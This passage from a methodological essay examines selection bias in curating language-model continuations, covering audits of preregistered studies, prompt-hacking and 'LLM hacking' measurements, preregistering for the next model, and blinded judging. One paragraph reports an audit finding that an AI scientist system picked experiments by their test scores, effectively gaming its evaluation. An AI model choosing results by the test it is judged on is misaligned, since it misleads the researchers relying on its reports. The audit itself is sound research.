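To find that out, someone has to read a sample of the rejected text. Suppose a colleague draws branch points at random until finding twenty at which exactly one of four continuations supported the theory about lost records. If the curator's choices had nothing to do with the theory, she would keep the supporting continuation at about five of the twenty. The chance that she would keep it at fifteen or more is only about four in a million. If three in ten continuations support the theory, as they did from the opening sentence in the earlier example, the colleague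 would have to read about two hundred paragraphs to find the twenty branch points, which is perhaps an afternoon's work.

The colleague should draw the sample herself and decide which continuations support the theory before she learns which ones the curator kept. She should also draw many of the branch points from near the top of the tree. In the earlier example, 90% of the continuations at the tenth branch point supported the theory, so all four would do so about two times in three. When they all do, the curator's choice can't favor the theory, so an audit of late branch points would make the curator look impartial even though her early choices had already steered the text toward it.

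### Whether choices can reveal a bias

If the audit finds that a researcher kept the continuation supporting her theory fifteen times out of twenty, she may have favoured her theory, or those continuations may have been better written. If the supporting continuations were better written throughout the tree, reading more of it won't show which explanation is right.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a simpler situation. A gambler faces several slot machines that pay out with unknown probabilities. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule after each play and chooses each machine with the probability she assigns to its being the best. An observer sees which machines she plays but not what they pay.

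Suppose she misreads some of the results. She reads a win as a win with probability u and a loss as a win with probability v. A machine that pays out with probability μ will seem to her to pay out with probability uμ + v(1 − μ). If she recognises every win but mistakes 40% of losses for wins, a machine that pays half the time will seem to pay 70% of the time. She will play it exactly as an unbiased gambler would play a machine that really pays 70% of the time. The observer can't tell the two gamblers apart, however long he watches. In simulations, standard classifiers and the best possible decision rule were right half the time, no better than guessing.

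Logs can still be useful despite this, because a full tree holds more than the observer has. A finished branch is like a list of plays, but the tree also contains the continuations the curator rejected. In the same simulations, an observer who also saw the payouts learned which gambler was biased. The proof also covers only a fixed tendency to misread results. With confirmation bias, the misreading depends on what the person already believes, and Biechy and colleagues leave open whether passive observation could detect that.

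Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can tell an unbiased gambler from one with a strong enough confirmation bias by making a machine pay nothing for a while. The unbiased gambler gives up the machine, while the biased one keeps playing because she discounts the losses. In one simulation, 16 forced losses were enough to separate them. They tested no human subjects, and they warn that a real user would find so many failures intolerable. They call for a strict ban on fabricated outcomes and say that tests on people should have low stakes, use verifiable counter-evidence, and involve only those who have consented.

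Luo and colleagues faced the same ambiguity in their audit of AI scientist systems and resolved it by changing the test scores. In the logs they selected, the experiment with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 picked it 82% of the time, which could have been for either reason. The researchers then reversed the test scores, left the other scores unchanged, and had the system choose again. It picked the same experiment only 31.5% of the time. It picked the experiment with the worst training and validation scores 49% of the time, up from zero, because that experiment now had the best test score.

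A colleague could do much the same with a curator who agrees to it, by going back to old branch points, rewriting the continuations so that the price war is now the better-written passage, and asking her to choose again. The log makes this possible by preserving the original options, but no one would learn why she made her old choices until she made new ones.

### Who changes their mind

The main reason to log every branch is to let other people check the record and make an honest count of the branches. This takes almost no extra effort if the curator archives branches instead of deleting them. Logging can't repair a leading prompt, but it lets a critic see that the prompt was leading.

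There is much less reason to think that logging changes the curator's own belief. She saw most of the rejected continuations when she rejected them. The Obsidian version of Loom displays the current passage together with its siblings, according to *Loom plugin for Obsidian*. A log therefore adds little that she hadn't already seen and discounted, except the totals, which she would have to count. janus could see a dozen alternatives at once and was still almost convinced of a false explanation. The researchers whom COMPare checked had their own plans on file and departed from them anyway. A curator might choose more carefully if she knew that a colleague would audit twenty of her branch points next week, but that would be because of the colleague. If nobody else opens the file, logging will probably leave her about as confident as before.

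## Fixing the plan in advance: audits of published studies

A log lets other people correct a curator's choices after she has made them. Preregistration is meant to settle those choices earlier, before she has results she might favor. The researcher files her hypothesis, method and planned analysis with a registry before the data exist.

### How a plan limits choices

Every study involves many small decisions, such as when to stop collecting data, which participants to exclude and which outcome to count. *Variability in Preprocessing and Analysis of the Error‐Related Negativity*, a review of research on a brain signal that follows mistakes, examined 202 studies and found that only two, which shared one project's data, used the same complete procedure. Even if each procedure is reasonable, a researcher who chooses after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the answer she hoped for.

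Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one shows a benefit is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers who can choose the outcome after seeing the results therefore have about a 40% chance of reporting that the drug works. If they name one outcome in advance, the chance is 5%.

Someone who runs only one analysis instead of all ten has the same problem if she would have run a different one on different data. The researcher with the theory about lost records could do this without noticing. One of her first four continuations digressed into the historian's childhood. If it mentioned a missing diary, she might count it as a story about lost records, even though she would never have thought of diaries otherwise. If she had written a rule beforehand, she would have known whether diaries count.

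Preregistration works only if the data don't exist yet, because a researcher who has seen the results can write a plan to fit them. The registry's date shows when the researcher filed the plan, but not what they had already seen. A researcher can generate a hundred continuations in private, whereas nobody can secretly run a large heart trial twice. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that rerunning an AI-agent experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, and proposes that plans disclose all earlier pilot runs.

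A Registered Report goes further than ordinary preregistration. The researcher submits her introduction and methods to a journal, which sends them to reviewers before she collects any data. If they approve, the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results. The reviewers can insist on a specific plan, and the journal cannot favour positive results, as it still can with ordinary preregistration. In 2013, *Cortex* became the first psychology journal to offer the format, although a parapsychology journal had run a prototype from 1976 to 1992, according to Wiseman and Watt (2026) in *Study preregistration*.

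### Whether preregistered studies report fewer successes

If flexible choices produce false successes, studies with fixed plans should succeed less often. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) checks this in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one American institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

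Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on at least one outcome that had not been declared as a main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the data, about half of the trials would have counted as successes, which is close to the earlier rate.

This is suggestive, but "registered" here means registered before publication, not before the data existed. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had started by then. Their researchers could not have registered before they began, though they may have registered before they saw any results. Around the same time, ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute took a more direct part in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't show that registration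 caused the decline.

The gap in psychology is about as large. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis tested in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. But the journals had promised to publish the Registered Reports whatever they found, so the 44% includes failures that might otherwise have gone unpublished. The comparison can't separate the effect of fixing the plan from the effect of publishing the failures.

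Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, compared effect sizes from papers with and without preregistration. They drew 900 effects at random from a century of papers without preregistration and took 93 from all the preregistered papers they could find. Among the effects they could express as correlations, the median size was 0.36 without preregistration and 0.16 with it. Results were significant in 79% of the studies without preregistration and 64% of the preregistered ones.

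These groups differed in other ways too. More than half of the preregistered studies were replications, and researchers may choose to replicate findings they already doubt. The gap was much larger in studies that compared different groups of people (0.34 against 0.12) than in studies that tested the same people under several conditions (0.38 against 0.31). Schäfer and Schwarz suggest that testing the same people usually gives a study more statistical power, which would leave less room for bias, but they had only 26 preregistered effects from studies of this kind.

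A later comparison, which excluded Registered Reports, accounted for differences in topic by pairing 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others that cited similar literature and came out in the same year. As Wiseman and Watt recount, about 68% of the results were positive in both groups. The preregistered effects were a little smaller on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and their researchers had more often calculated the sample size they needed in advance.

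The way the team counted tests weakens this null result. Without a preregistered plan, it is hard to tell which of a paper's hypotheses mattered most, so the team counted nearly every test in papers that lacked one. That probably brought in minor results and lowered those papers' success rate. Even so, this is the best-matched of these comparisons, and summaries of the evidence sometimes give the wrong impression of it. Vaccaro, for example, writes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, but the matched comparison did not clearly find either.

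### Whether someone has to review the plan

The results may be mixed because plans help only when somebody checks them. Wiseman and Watt tested a registry for parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. Its staff review every plan for a confirmatory study and have asked for revisions to almost all of them. Researchers can't change or withdraw a plan once testing has started. Studies in this registry supported 16 of their 100 hypotheses, compared with 95 of 204 (47%) for unregistered studies in the same journals.

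Parapsychology is useful here because most scientists have a firm view of the right answer. If psychic abilities don't exist, no more than about 5% of properly conducted tests should appear to support them. On that assumption, a literature can contain many false successes (the 47% rate), and reviewing plans doesn't remove them all (the 16% rate). But the difference between the rates may exaggerate the effect of review, because the registry also includes results that no journal published. Watt co-founded the registry, and the studies were not randomly assigned to it. She and Wiseman describe their findings as indicative rather than definitive.

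Other results fit their explanation less well. Only 16 of the preregistered papers that Schäfer and Schwarz found were described as Registered Reports, and the rest also had much smaller effects than papers without preregistration. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* found that 81% of 26 preregistered studies reported at least one significant effect, compared with 97% of 489 others, although the preregistered ones were again more likely to be replications. The evidence is therefore stronger for plans that an outsider has reviewed than for plans that a researcher files alone, but none of these comparisons assigned preregistration at random. Careful researchers may be more likely to preregister, and they might have reported fewer false successes anyway.

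### How often researchers depart from their plans

A plan can't limit a researcher's choices if the researcher doesn't follow it. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined the first papers to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, published between 2015 and 2017. They excluded 11 of the 38 plans they found, because they couldn't tell which version was final or because the plan lacked basic details, such as a statistical analysis or a sample size.

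They compared the other 27 plans with the published studies. Two studies followed their plans completely and one disclosed every departure. The remaining 24 (89%) had at least one departure that the paper did not fully disclose. These usually concerned the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding data (12 studies).

Claesen and colleagues showed their assessments to the original researchers and corrected some of them. The researchers explained that reviewers had asked for changes, that the plan contained a typing error, or that a detail had seemed too trivial to report. Some departures were trivial. One team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake, and disclosed the error. Departing from a bad plan can also improve a study, and Claesen and colleagues stress that their findings are not evidence of deliberate manipulation. But readers of a paper with a badge will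 probably assume that the researchers followed their plan, and in most of these papers they did not fully follow it.

The problem extended beyond the early adopters. In *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024) audited 300 studies and again found vague plans and frequent undisclosed departures, with no sign of improvement over time. Changing a hypothesis is more serious than adding one child to the sample. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 plans with the resulting articles and found that 52% of studies left out a planned hypothesis, 57% added one, and 18% changed the direction of a prediction. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, Peter Clayson and colleagues audited 92 published brain studies that used scalp electrodes and found that only 15 fully matched their plans, even though the sample included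 Registered Reports.

These audits affect how we should read the comparisons of success rates. If most researchers who file a plan depart from it, the comparisons measure the effect of filing a plan, and following one could have a larger effect. The effect of filing is more relevant to a curator, because she can't assume that she will follow her plan more closely than the psychologists followed theirs.

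### A retraction over preregistration

Even experts on preregistration can get this wrong. In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues, including some of the best-known advocates of preregistration, published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects and tried to replicate them with large samples and preregistered tests. The paper reported that 86% of the attempts succeeded, compared with about half in earlier replication projects, and presented this as support for rigorous practices such as preregistration.

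The paper said that the overall analysis behind its title had been planned in advance, but only the individual experiments had plans. Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, examined the project's public records and raised this with the journal, which retracted the paper in September 2024. In its notice, the journal also said that the researchers had misstated what the project was designed to test and had chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data. The researchers accepted that the statements about preregistration were wrong but disputed the other concerns.

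The case shows that a researcher can sincerely believe in fixing plans in advance and still lose track of which decisions a plan covered. A curator could easily do the same by registering her prompts and then choosing which comparison between them to report after reading the output. The public records helped here, but only because two people read them. The case doesn't show that the 16 effects were false or that preregistration fails to help.

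### Whether a plan improves the idea

Szollosi and colleagues argue in *Is preregistration worthwhile?* (2020) that preregistration addresses the wrong problem because it does nothing to improve theories. A test is evidence about a theory only if the theory implies the prediction, and a researcher with a vague theory can preregister a prediction that it doesn't imply. Even if she follows the plan carefully and the prediction comes true, the theory is no better supported than before.

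Defenders reply that preregistration has the narrower purpose of letting other people judge how easily a claim could have failed its test. Readers will give less weight to a researcher's success if they know she could have chosen any of ten outcomes, and they can check the plan to see whether she could. Some defenders add that writing a plan makes people think harder about a study. The larger samples in the matched comparison are consistent with this, but they are evidence of better statistics, not better theories.

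The critics' point matters more for a curator. Suppose the researcher preregisters that at least 30 of 100 continuations will blame lost records, and 35 do. Her theory is about organisations and implies nothing about how often a language model will do so, so the result doesn't support it, even if she followed the plan perfectly.

### Exploring first and confirming once

Most curation is exploration. The curator doesn't know what she is looking for until she sees it, so a plan for a whole session in Loom would either be too vague to limit her or prevent her from following anything unexpected. She can instead explore freely, treat the results only as a source of ideas, and then fix one prompt and one criterion for a single confirmatory run. The parapsychology registry makes a similar distinction. It has accepted 53 confirmatory studies and 45 exploratory ones, and asks for much less detail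 about the exploratory ones.

The separate run corrects for luck during exploration. Suppose the researcher tries twenty opening sentences and samples ten continuations from each. Even if every sentence produces a continuation that supports her theory 30% of the time, there is a 62% chance that at least one will produce six or more. She might then believe that sentence produces supporting continuations 60% of the time. A new run of 100 continuations from it would contain about 30 supporting ones, and the chance of getting 45 or more would be about one in a thousand.

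Her plan for this run should state:

- the exact opening sentence, the model version and the sampling settings
- the number of continuations, with every one starting from that sentence and none extended or thrown away
- a rule for what counts as support, including borderline cases such as the missing diary
- the result that would make her give up the claim
- all the earlier runs she made, and with which prompts

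The last item matters because the run is a much weaker test if she has already tried the same sentence many times. If 60 of 100 continuations supported her theory last week, more than 40 of the next 100 almost certainly will too, since they come from the same model and the same text. Such a run is still useful for checking her counting.

The researcher needs a confirmatory study of organisations to support the theory, and not only a claim about what the model writes. She could choose a hundred firms that went bankrupt and a hundred similar ones that survived, define in advance what counts as ceasing to write things down, and then look at what each firm did.

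The audits all concern clinical trials and research on people, so they show only indirectly how well a plan would restrain a curator. Her confirmatory run is simpler than most of those studies. If she counts every continuation, she has no participants to exclude and only one proportion to calculate, which removes the steps where psychologists most often departed from their plans. But she can generate the data privately before she files a plan, and she usually has no journal or reviewer to satisfy. She can also file several plans and mention only the one that worked, unless the registry is public and doesn't let her withdraw the others.

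The researcher can reduce these risks by asking a colleague to write a new opening sentence from a short description of the topic and run the model on it. That way, the researcher has no chance to try the sentence first.

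## Fixing prompts in advance: experiments that rerun language models

Researchers can easily rerun a language model experiment with many different prompts to measure how far the result depends on the prompt. Nobody can rerun a clinical trial that way to test how much its plan matters. Most researchers who have measured the effect of prompts have studied annotation, in which a model sorts existing texts into categories and the researcher compares the counts.

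*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that a Mistral model labelled the stance of 37.1% of texts about abortion as "against" when the prompt stressed safety, and 53.9% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. The share in the reference labels was 67.5%. Either prompt would look sensible in a plan. Fixing one in advance would have stopped a researcher from picking the result she preferred, but her figure would still have been at least 13 points too low.

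The choice of model matters too. In both case studies in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), changing the model but keeping the same data, design and code changed the quantitative conclusions. Readers often can't check such choices because social scientists report their models and settings inconsistently, according to *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026). That paper describes one study that resampled a model until it produced a number, much as janus sampled until a continuation was good enough.

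In the opinion paper *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) use "prompt-hacking" to mean rewording a prompt, knowingly or not, until the output supports the conclusion a researcher wants. They report no experiments and credit two articles from 2024 with raising the problem. They recommend preregistering prompts and recording every later change, but their main advice is not to use language models for most data analysis.

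### LLM hacking

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of LLM hacking, which it defines as reaching a wrong research conclusion because of the model, prompt or settings, on purpose or by accident.

The researchers took 37 annotation tasks from published social science and wrote 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more economically right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels, then again with labels from each combination of 18 models and five to seven prompts. They counted a combination's conclusion as wrong if its test disagreed with the human-label test about whether the difference was significant or about its direction.

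The table shows how often at least one combination led to each kind of wrong conclusion.

| Wrong conclusion | All 18 models | Seven best models |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a difference where the human labels show none | 94.4% | 69.7% |
| Missing a difference that the human labels show | 98.1% | 68.1% |
| Finding a difference in the opposite direction | 68.3% | 19.9% |

A researcher who tries every combination and reports one result can therefore support almost any claim. But the percentages in the middle column partly reflect the number of attempts. If each of 90 combinations had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 99%, even if the labels were no worse than any other data.

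The error rates for single combinations are more worrying. On average, the models found a difference where the human labels showed none in 26% to 33% of cases, rather than the 5% the test should allow. A researcher who fixed one model and one prompt in advance would still have faced this risk. Some of these errors may be real differences that the human-label test missed, but Baumann and colleagues found that their estimates changed little when they allowed for this.

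They also report that prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that their statistical model could explain. Prompts with worked examples or more detail barely reduced errors overall. This is compatible with the abortion example, because a new wording can still reverse the result for a particular hypothesis, and no style of prompt reliably prevents that.

Baumann and colleagues recommend registering every combination of model and prompt in advance and reporting all of them. Requiring the same result from a second model helps less. When two of the seven best models had to give the same false positive with the same prompt, a researcher could still find such a pair for 61.1% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference. Using 100 human labels and no model reduced false positives to around 10%, but such a small sample will miss many real differences.

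### One experiment in 2,430 versions

Vaccaro shows the same freedom in experiments that treat the model as the participant. She chose anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, because it is one of the most reliable findings about human judgement. She created 2,430 versions of the experiment by combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers.

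She scored each version on an index where zero means no anchoring and human results usually fall between 0.3 and 0.6. The scores ranged from strongly negative, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could pick versions from this set to report that models anchor as people do, don't anchor, or move away from the anchor. The researcher could even pick three models that agreed and present them as a check on the finding.

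This range overstates the effect of prompt wording, since it also includes differences between models and questions. Some of these differences may be real findings rather than results of arbitrary choices, since a model could well anchor on one question and not on another. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models anchor.

Her catalogue of researchers' choices is more directly useful to a curator. It lists 31 kinds of choice, from the model to the final report. Several are routine in Loom, such as how much context to include, how many continuations to sample and when to try again. The catalogue also includes choosing between a base model and a fine-tuned one based on which gives the expected result.

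### When the prompt is older than the plan

Anyone can query a released model before registering a plan. A researcher could run a prompt on Monday, register it on Tuesday and run it again on Wednesday. At a temperature of zero, the second run will be almost identical to the first, so she would already know the result when she registered, even if the plan's date is genuine and she follows it exactly.

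For this reason, the economist John Horton and his colleagues doubted that preregistration is very useful when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because expense no longer discourages people from trying many versions. She seems right about the need, but Horton's group is right that the date of a preregistration proves little by itself.

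Vaccaro's template asks how many prompts the researcher tried in pilot runs, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. It also asks for the full text of each prompt, the exact model version and the rules for retrying or discarding outputs, and the researcher must confirm that data collection hasn't begun. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest people can lie on the form but argues that a written record makes lying riskier. For an honest curator, the greater problem may be forgetting how many openings she tried, which a saved tree would show.

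Disclosure also doesn't tell readers how much to discount the result. If the curator reports that she tried fifteen opening sentences, readers still can't tell whether the one she registered did well by luck or because it leads the model towards her theory. The template also lets her register a whole set of prompts and report the results for every one, which works better. If only one of the fifteen openings produces stories about lost records, readers will suspect that opening.

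### Waiting for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stricter solution. The researcher tries out prompts freely on current models, then registers her final prompt, settings and analysis, and a rule for which future models qualify. She runs the plan on the first qualifying model to come out. She can't have tuned her prompt to a model that didn't exist when she registered. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, or she could skip a model whose results she disliked.

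They tested this on two tasks with no true effect. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. Public chatbots were not yet widely available, so any "AI" label was presumably wrong. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change what these people ate, and the later day had fewer calories in about half of the pairs. The imagined researcher wants to report many AI-written reviews, or a drop in calories on the later day.

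Thomas and colleagues ran both tasks with 11 configurations of prompt and settings on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. One prompt described AI detection, or the imaginary diet treatment, as promising. Others asked the model to consider evidence for the desired answer. Some configurations changed only the temperature or submitted ten items at once. They counted a configuration as hacking a model if at least 3% of the model's labels were "AI", or if the model picked the later day at least 53% of the time. For each hack, they checked whether the same configuration also hacked the next model that gave valid answers.

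The next model blocked most hacks, including 17 of 23 (73.9%) in the review task and 32 of 44 (72.7%) in the diary task. The share blocked stayed at 60% or more when the researcher chose her configuration strategically, and at 50% or more when she considered only one company's models.

Fourteen of the models came out before Thomas and colleagues registered their own plan on March 25, 2026. The first qualifying model after that was Grok 4.20, six days later. Seven configurations had hacked the model before it, GPT 5.4, and only one of them also hacked Grok 4.20. They disclose that starting from GPT 5.4 departed from the plan, which didn't list it as a pilot model because it had come out shortly before the plan was due. The departure didn't improve their result, because Grok 4.20 would have blocked all five hacks if they had started from GPT 5.3 Chat instead.

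Waiting for a newer model isn't enough if the researcher hasn't committed to a plan. Four of the six later models still had at least one configuration that hacked them, so a researcher who was free to search would often have found one. Someone who registered on a random day during the study would have waited a median of only 10.3 days for the next model.

### How much of the blocking was chance

A blocking rate of 73% needs a comparison, since a hack can fail to repeat either because the new model resists the prompt or because the original result was luck.

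In the diary task, luck could explain most of the results that reached the 53% threshold. A model that guessed at random would pick the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. A recount of the published results shows that 44 of the 184 valid combinations of model and configuration (24%) reached the threshold, fewer than guessing would produce. Only two reached 59%, the level at which Thomas and colleagues say a conventional test would be significant. They chose the lower threshold to detect small shifts, but a three-point shift is smaller than the ordinary sampling error with 100 pairs. By the conventional standard, there was almost no p-hacking in this task for the next model to block.

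The review task is harder to explain by guessing, because a model that made no errors would never cross the threshold. Even so, 23 of 197 valid combinations (12%) crossed it. Ten of these had exactly three "AI" labels, so one fewer mistake would have put each of them below the threshold.

If hacks on one model were unrelated to hacks on the next, the next model would block about 88% of them in the review task and 76% in the diary task, because most combinations don't cross the threshold. The reported rates are lower than both, so hacks carried over slightly more often than they would between unrelated models, although the numbers are too small to be sure of this. The preregistered run is also inconclusive, because even if all six of its diary hacks had been luck, the next model would have blocked five or more of them about 40% of the time.

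Some of the blocking was real, however. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received ten reviews at a time, it labelled between 11% and 13% of them as AI-written under three different settings. The next model to give valid answers labelled none as AI-written. If the true rate were 13%, zero in 100 would occur less than once in a million tries, so the fault was specific to one model and the protocol would have exposed it.

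The prompt that described AI detection as promising shows the opposite problem. It crossed the threshold on five successive OpenAI models, from GPT 5 Chat to GPT 5.4. The protocol counts four of these five hacks as blocked, because the next release usually came from another company. If the researcher had registered "the next OpenAI model", four of the five would have carried over. This example supports Thomas and colleagues' recommendation to name several companies. It also suggests that a leading prompt can keep its effect across a family of models.

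### What a rerun on fresh items would add

Thomas and colleagues do not report a comparison run of each hack on the same model with new reviews or diaries. If a configuration has no effect and reached 53% by luck, a run on 100 new diary pairs will fall below 53% about 69% of the time. This is close to the 72.7% they report for the next model, so changing the model may have had very little further effect in that task.

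Suppose the configuration does make the model pick the later day 60% of the time. A rerun on new pairs would still have about a 94% chance of reaching 53%, while a new model without the weakness would have only a 31% chance. The difference between these chances would measure what a researcher gains by waiting.

Thomas and colleagues compared the next model with a rerun of the same one, but only for true effects. They resampled the diary pairs so that the later day really was lower in 55% to 95% of them. The next model detected these effects again about as often as the same model did on another resample. So waiting for the next model doesn't seem to lose real findings, but the comparison doesn't show how many false ones a rerun of the same model would have caught.

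A curator has no stock of reviews or diaries to draw on, so the closest thing she has to a fresh item is a colleague's new opening on the same subject.

### A preregistration for a curated session

Suppose lost records were to blame in about half of the stories from the researcher's exploratory sessions. She thinks the model tends to write such stories this often, while a critic thinks her choices raised the share from 30%. She can preregister a test of these two explanations.

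| Item | What she commits to |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model often blames lost records for a firm's collapse, even when nobody steers it |
| Model | One base model, identified by the fingerprint of its weights file and the numerical precision at which it runs |
| Opening A | "Twenty years after the company collapsed, a historian set out to learn what had gone wrong." |
| Opening B, from a colleague | "The firm had four thousand employees when it failed. This is an account of why." |
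| Settings | Temperature 1, no cut-off for unlikely words, at most 200 tokens per paragraph, no hidden memory |
| Number and depth | 100 separate stories from each opening, each four paragraphs long |
| Selection rule | The program samples one continuation per paragraph and keeps it, unless it is empty or repeats the text above. It then samples once more; if that fails too, the story counts as not supporting the claim |
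| Support | The story names missing, unwritten or unread business records as the main cause. A private diary doesn't count |
| Failure | Fewer than 40 of the 100 stories from either opening support the claim |
| Curated comparison | She then curates 20 stories from Opening A, choosing one of four continuations for each paragraph by the quality of the writing alone |
| Earlier runs | Every opening she has tried, with its results. Nobody has run Opening B |

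The colleague's opening leaves out the historian because historians work with archives, so the researcher's original sentence may have hinted at lost records. If the claim holds for Opening A and fails for Opening B, that hint is a likely explanation.

The cut-off of 40 separates the two views well. If the true rate is 30%, the chance of 40 or more supporting stories from one opening is about 2%. If it is 50%, the chance of fewer than 40 is also about 2%. She counts each story once, however many of its paragraphs mention records, because later paragraphs tend to agree with earlier ones.

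Comparing curated stories with unselected ones provides the control that janus's sessions lacked. Suppose lost records are to blame in 30% of the unselected stories from Opening A but in 14 of her 20 curated ones. Luck is a poor explanation, since a result like that would occur about once in 4,000 tries at the unselected rate. Her choices made the difference, although she may have chosen the stories about lost records simply because they were better written.

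A curator should also decide in advance what will happen if she departs from the plan. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which reports four preregistered studies of a language model, has a good rule for this. The plan for its fourth study fixed the exact prompts and the graphics card, and allowed one change of hardware before the first replication run. Any recorded deviation would reduce every claim to "descriptive only". A deviation occurred, so the researchers applied the rule and gave no verdict on their hypotheses. A curator who can't give a verdict for this reason can still publish her counts, and readers will know to treat them as descriptive.

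This plan would show only whether the model tends to write such stories after two openings. There is no direct evidence that such a plan makes curators less likely to believe their own selections. Baumann and colleagues and Thomas and colleagues tested models trained to follow instructions, on tasks with a fixed set of answers. A curator's task is much more open, so she probably has more room to steer than the researchers they imagined.

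### Waiting for the next base model

The researcher could also register her plan for the next base model. The median wait of 10.3 days covers only conversational models from four large companies, and developers release large base models much less often. She might wait many months and then find that no one hosts the new one. If the model comes out after she has published her theory, its training data may also include her own writing about it.

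She can get part of the benefit from existing models. Before filing, she lists five base models from different developers, and afterwards a colleague picks one at random and runs the plan on it. She could still secretly try her prompt on all five beforehand, but to be sure of passing she would need a prompt that works on every one, which is harder than tuning it to one model. If the claim fails on the chosen model, she learns within a day that the tendency may be specific to her usual model and not general to base models.

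## Blind and third-party selection: comparisons of blinded and unblinded judges

Exploration requires someone to choose which samples to keep, unlike the plan above, in which the program keeps whatever it samples. A curator can reduce her influence on these choices by hiding information from whoever makes them, or by having someone with no stake in the answer make them.

Blind selection and third-party selection are different safeguards, though people often treat them as one. A colleague who gains nothing from the theory about lost records may still pick continuations that fit it if the curator has told him what she hopes to find. The curator can choose without seeing which prompt produced which continuation, but she will still want her theory to be right. Because she already knows the theory, only another person can choose without knowing it.

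Medical researchers have studied both remedies by comparing judges who know which treatment a patient received with judges who don't, and judges who work on a trial with judges from outside it.

### Two judges for the same patients

In a few trials, one judge who knows the treatment and another who doesn't both decide whether each patient recovered. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), collected 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes were matters of personal judgement, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe someone's angina was.

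Each trial had two estimates of the treatment's effect, one from the blinded judgements and one from the unblinded ones. Each estimate was an odds ratio, which is the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds without it. The unblinded odds ratio divided by the blinded one is below 1 when the unblinded judges made the treatment look better. The average across the trials was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96.

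Suppose blinded judges find that 40 of 100 treated wounds and 50 of 100 untreated wounds have failed to heal. If unblinded judges agree about the untreated wounds, a ratio of 0.64 means they count 30 failures among the treated ones, so the apparent benefit doubles from 10 wounds in 100 to 20.

The unblinded judges counted 18% fewer failures than the blinded judges among control patients and 35% fewer among treated patients. In the median trial, changing the verdict on 3% of patients would have removed the bias, and the two judges agreed on 78% of patients. A colleague's agreement with most of a curator's choices therefore doesn't show that those choices are unbiased.

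Results are similar for other kinds of outcome. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that unblinded judges exaggerated effects by 0.23 standard deviations when they scored patients on a scale. When the outcome was the time until an event, the ratio was 0.73.

Both judges saw the same patients, so differences between patients can't explain these results. But the judges often differed in other ways. One might be a doctor inspecting a wound and the other a nurse looking at a photograph, and all 21 trials had such complications. The ratios ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and in one trial the judges probably favoured the established treatment over the new one. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using the average ratio to correct the result of any single trial.

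### Comparing whole trials

Most trials use only blinded or only unblinded judges, so a larger study has to compare trials with each other. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues did this in the MetaBLIND project, reported in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020). They looked for meta-analyses, which combine trials of similar treatments, with both blinded and unblinded trials. They compared the two groups within each meta-analysis, then averaged the differences.

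The investigators expected to confirm that blinding matters but did not. For judges of subjective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01 across 397 trials (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18). Even for the most subjective outcomes there was no sign of exaggeration, although the interval was wide (0.75 to 1.63).

This design shows whether blinded and unblinded trials report different results on average, but the trials may also differ in many other ways. For example, trials with blinded judges were more likely to hide the next patient's assigned treatment from the staff who enrol patients, which should have made unblinded trials look more biased. Other differences could have hidden a real bias. Unblinded trials may more often test a treatment under everyday conditions, where it works less well, and some judges in "blinded" trials may have worked out which patients received which treatment.

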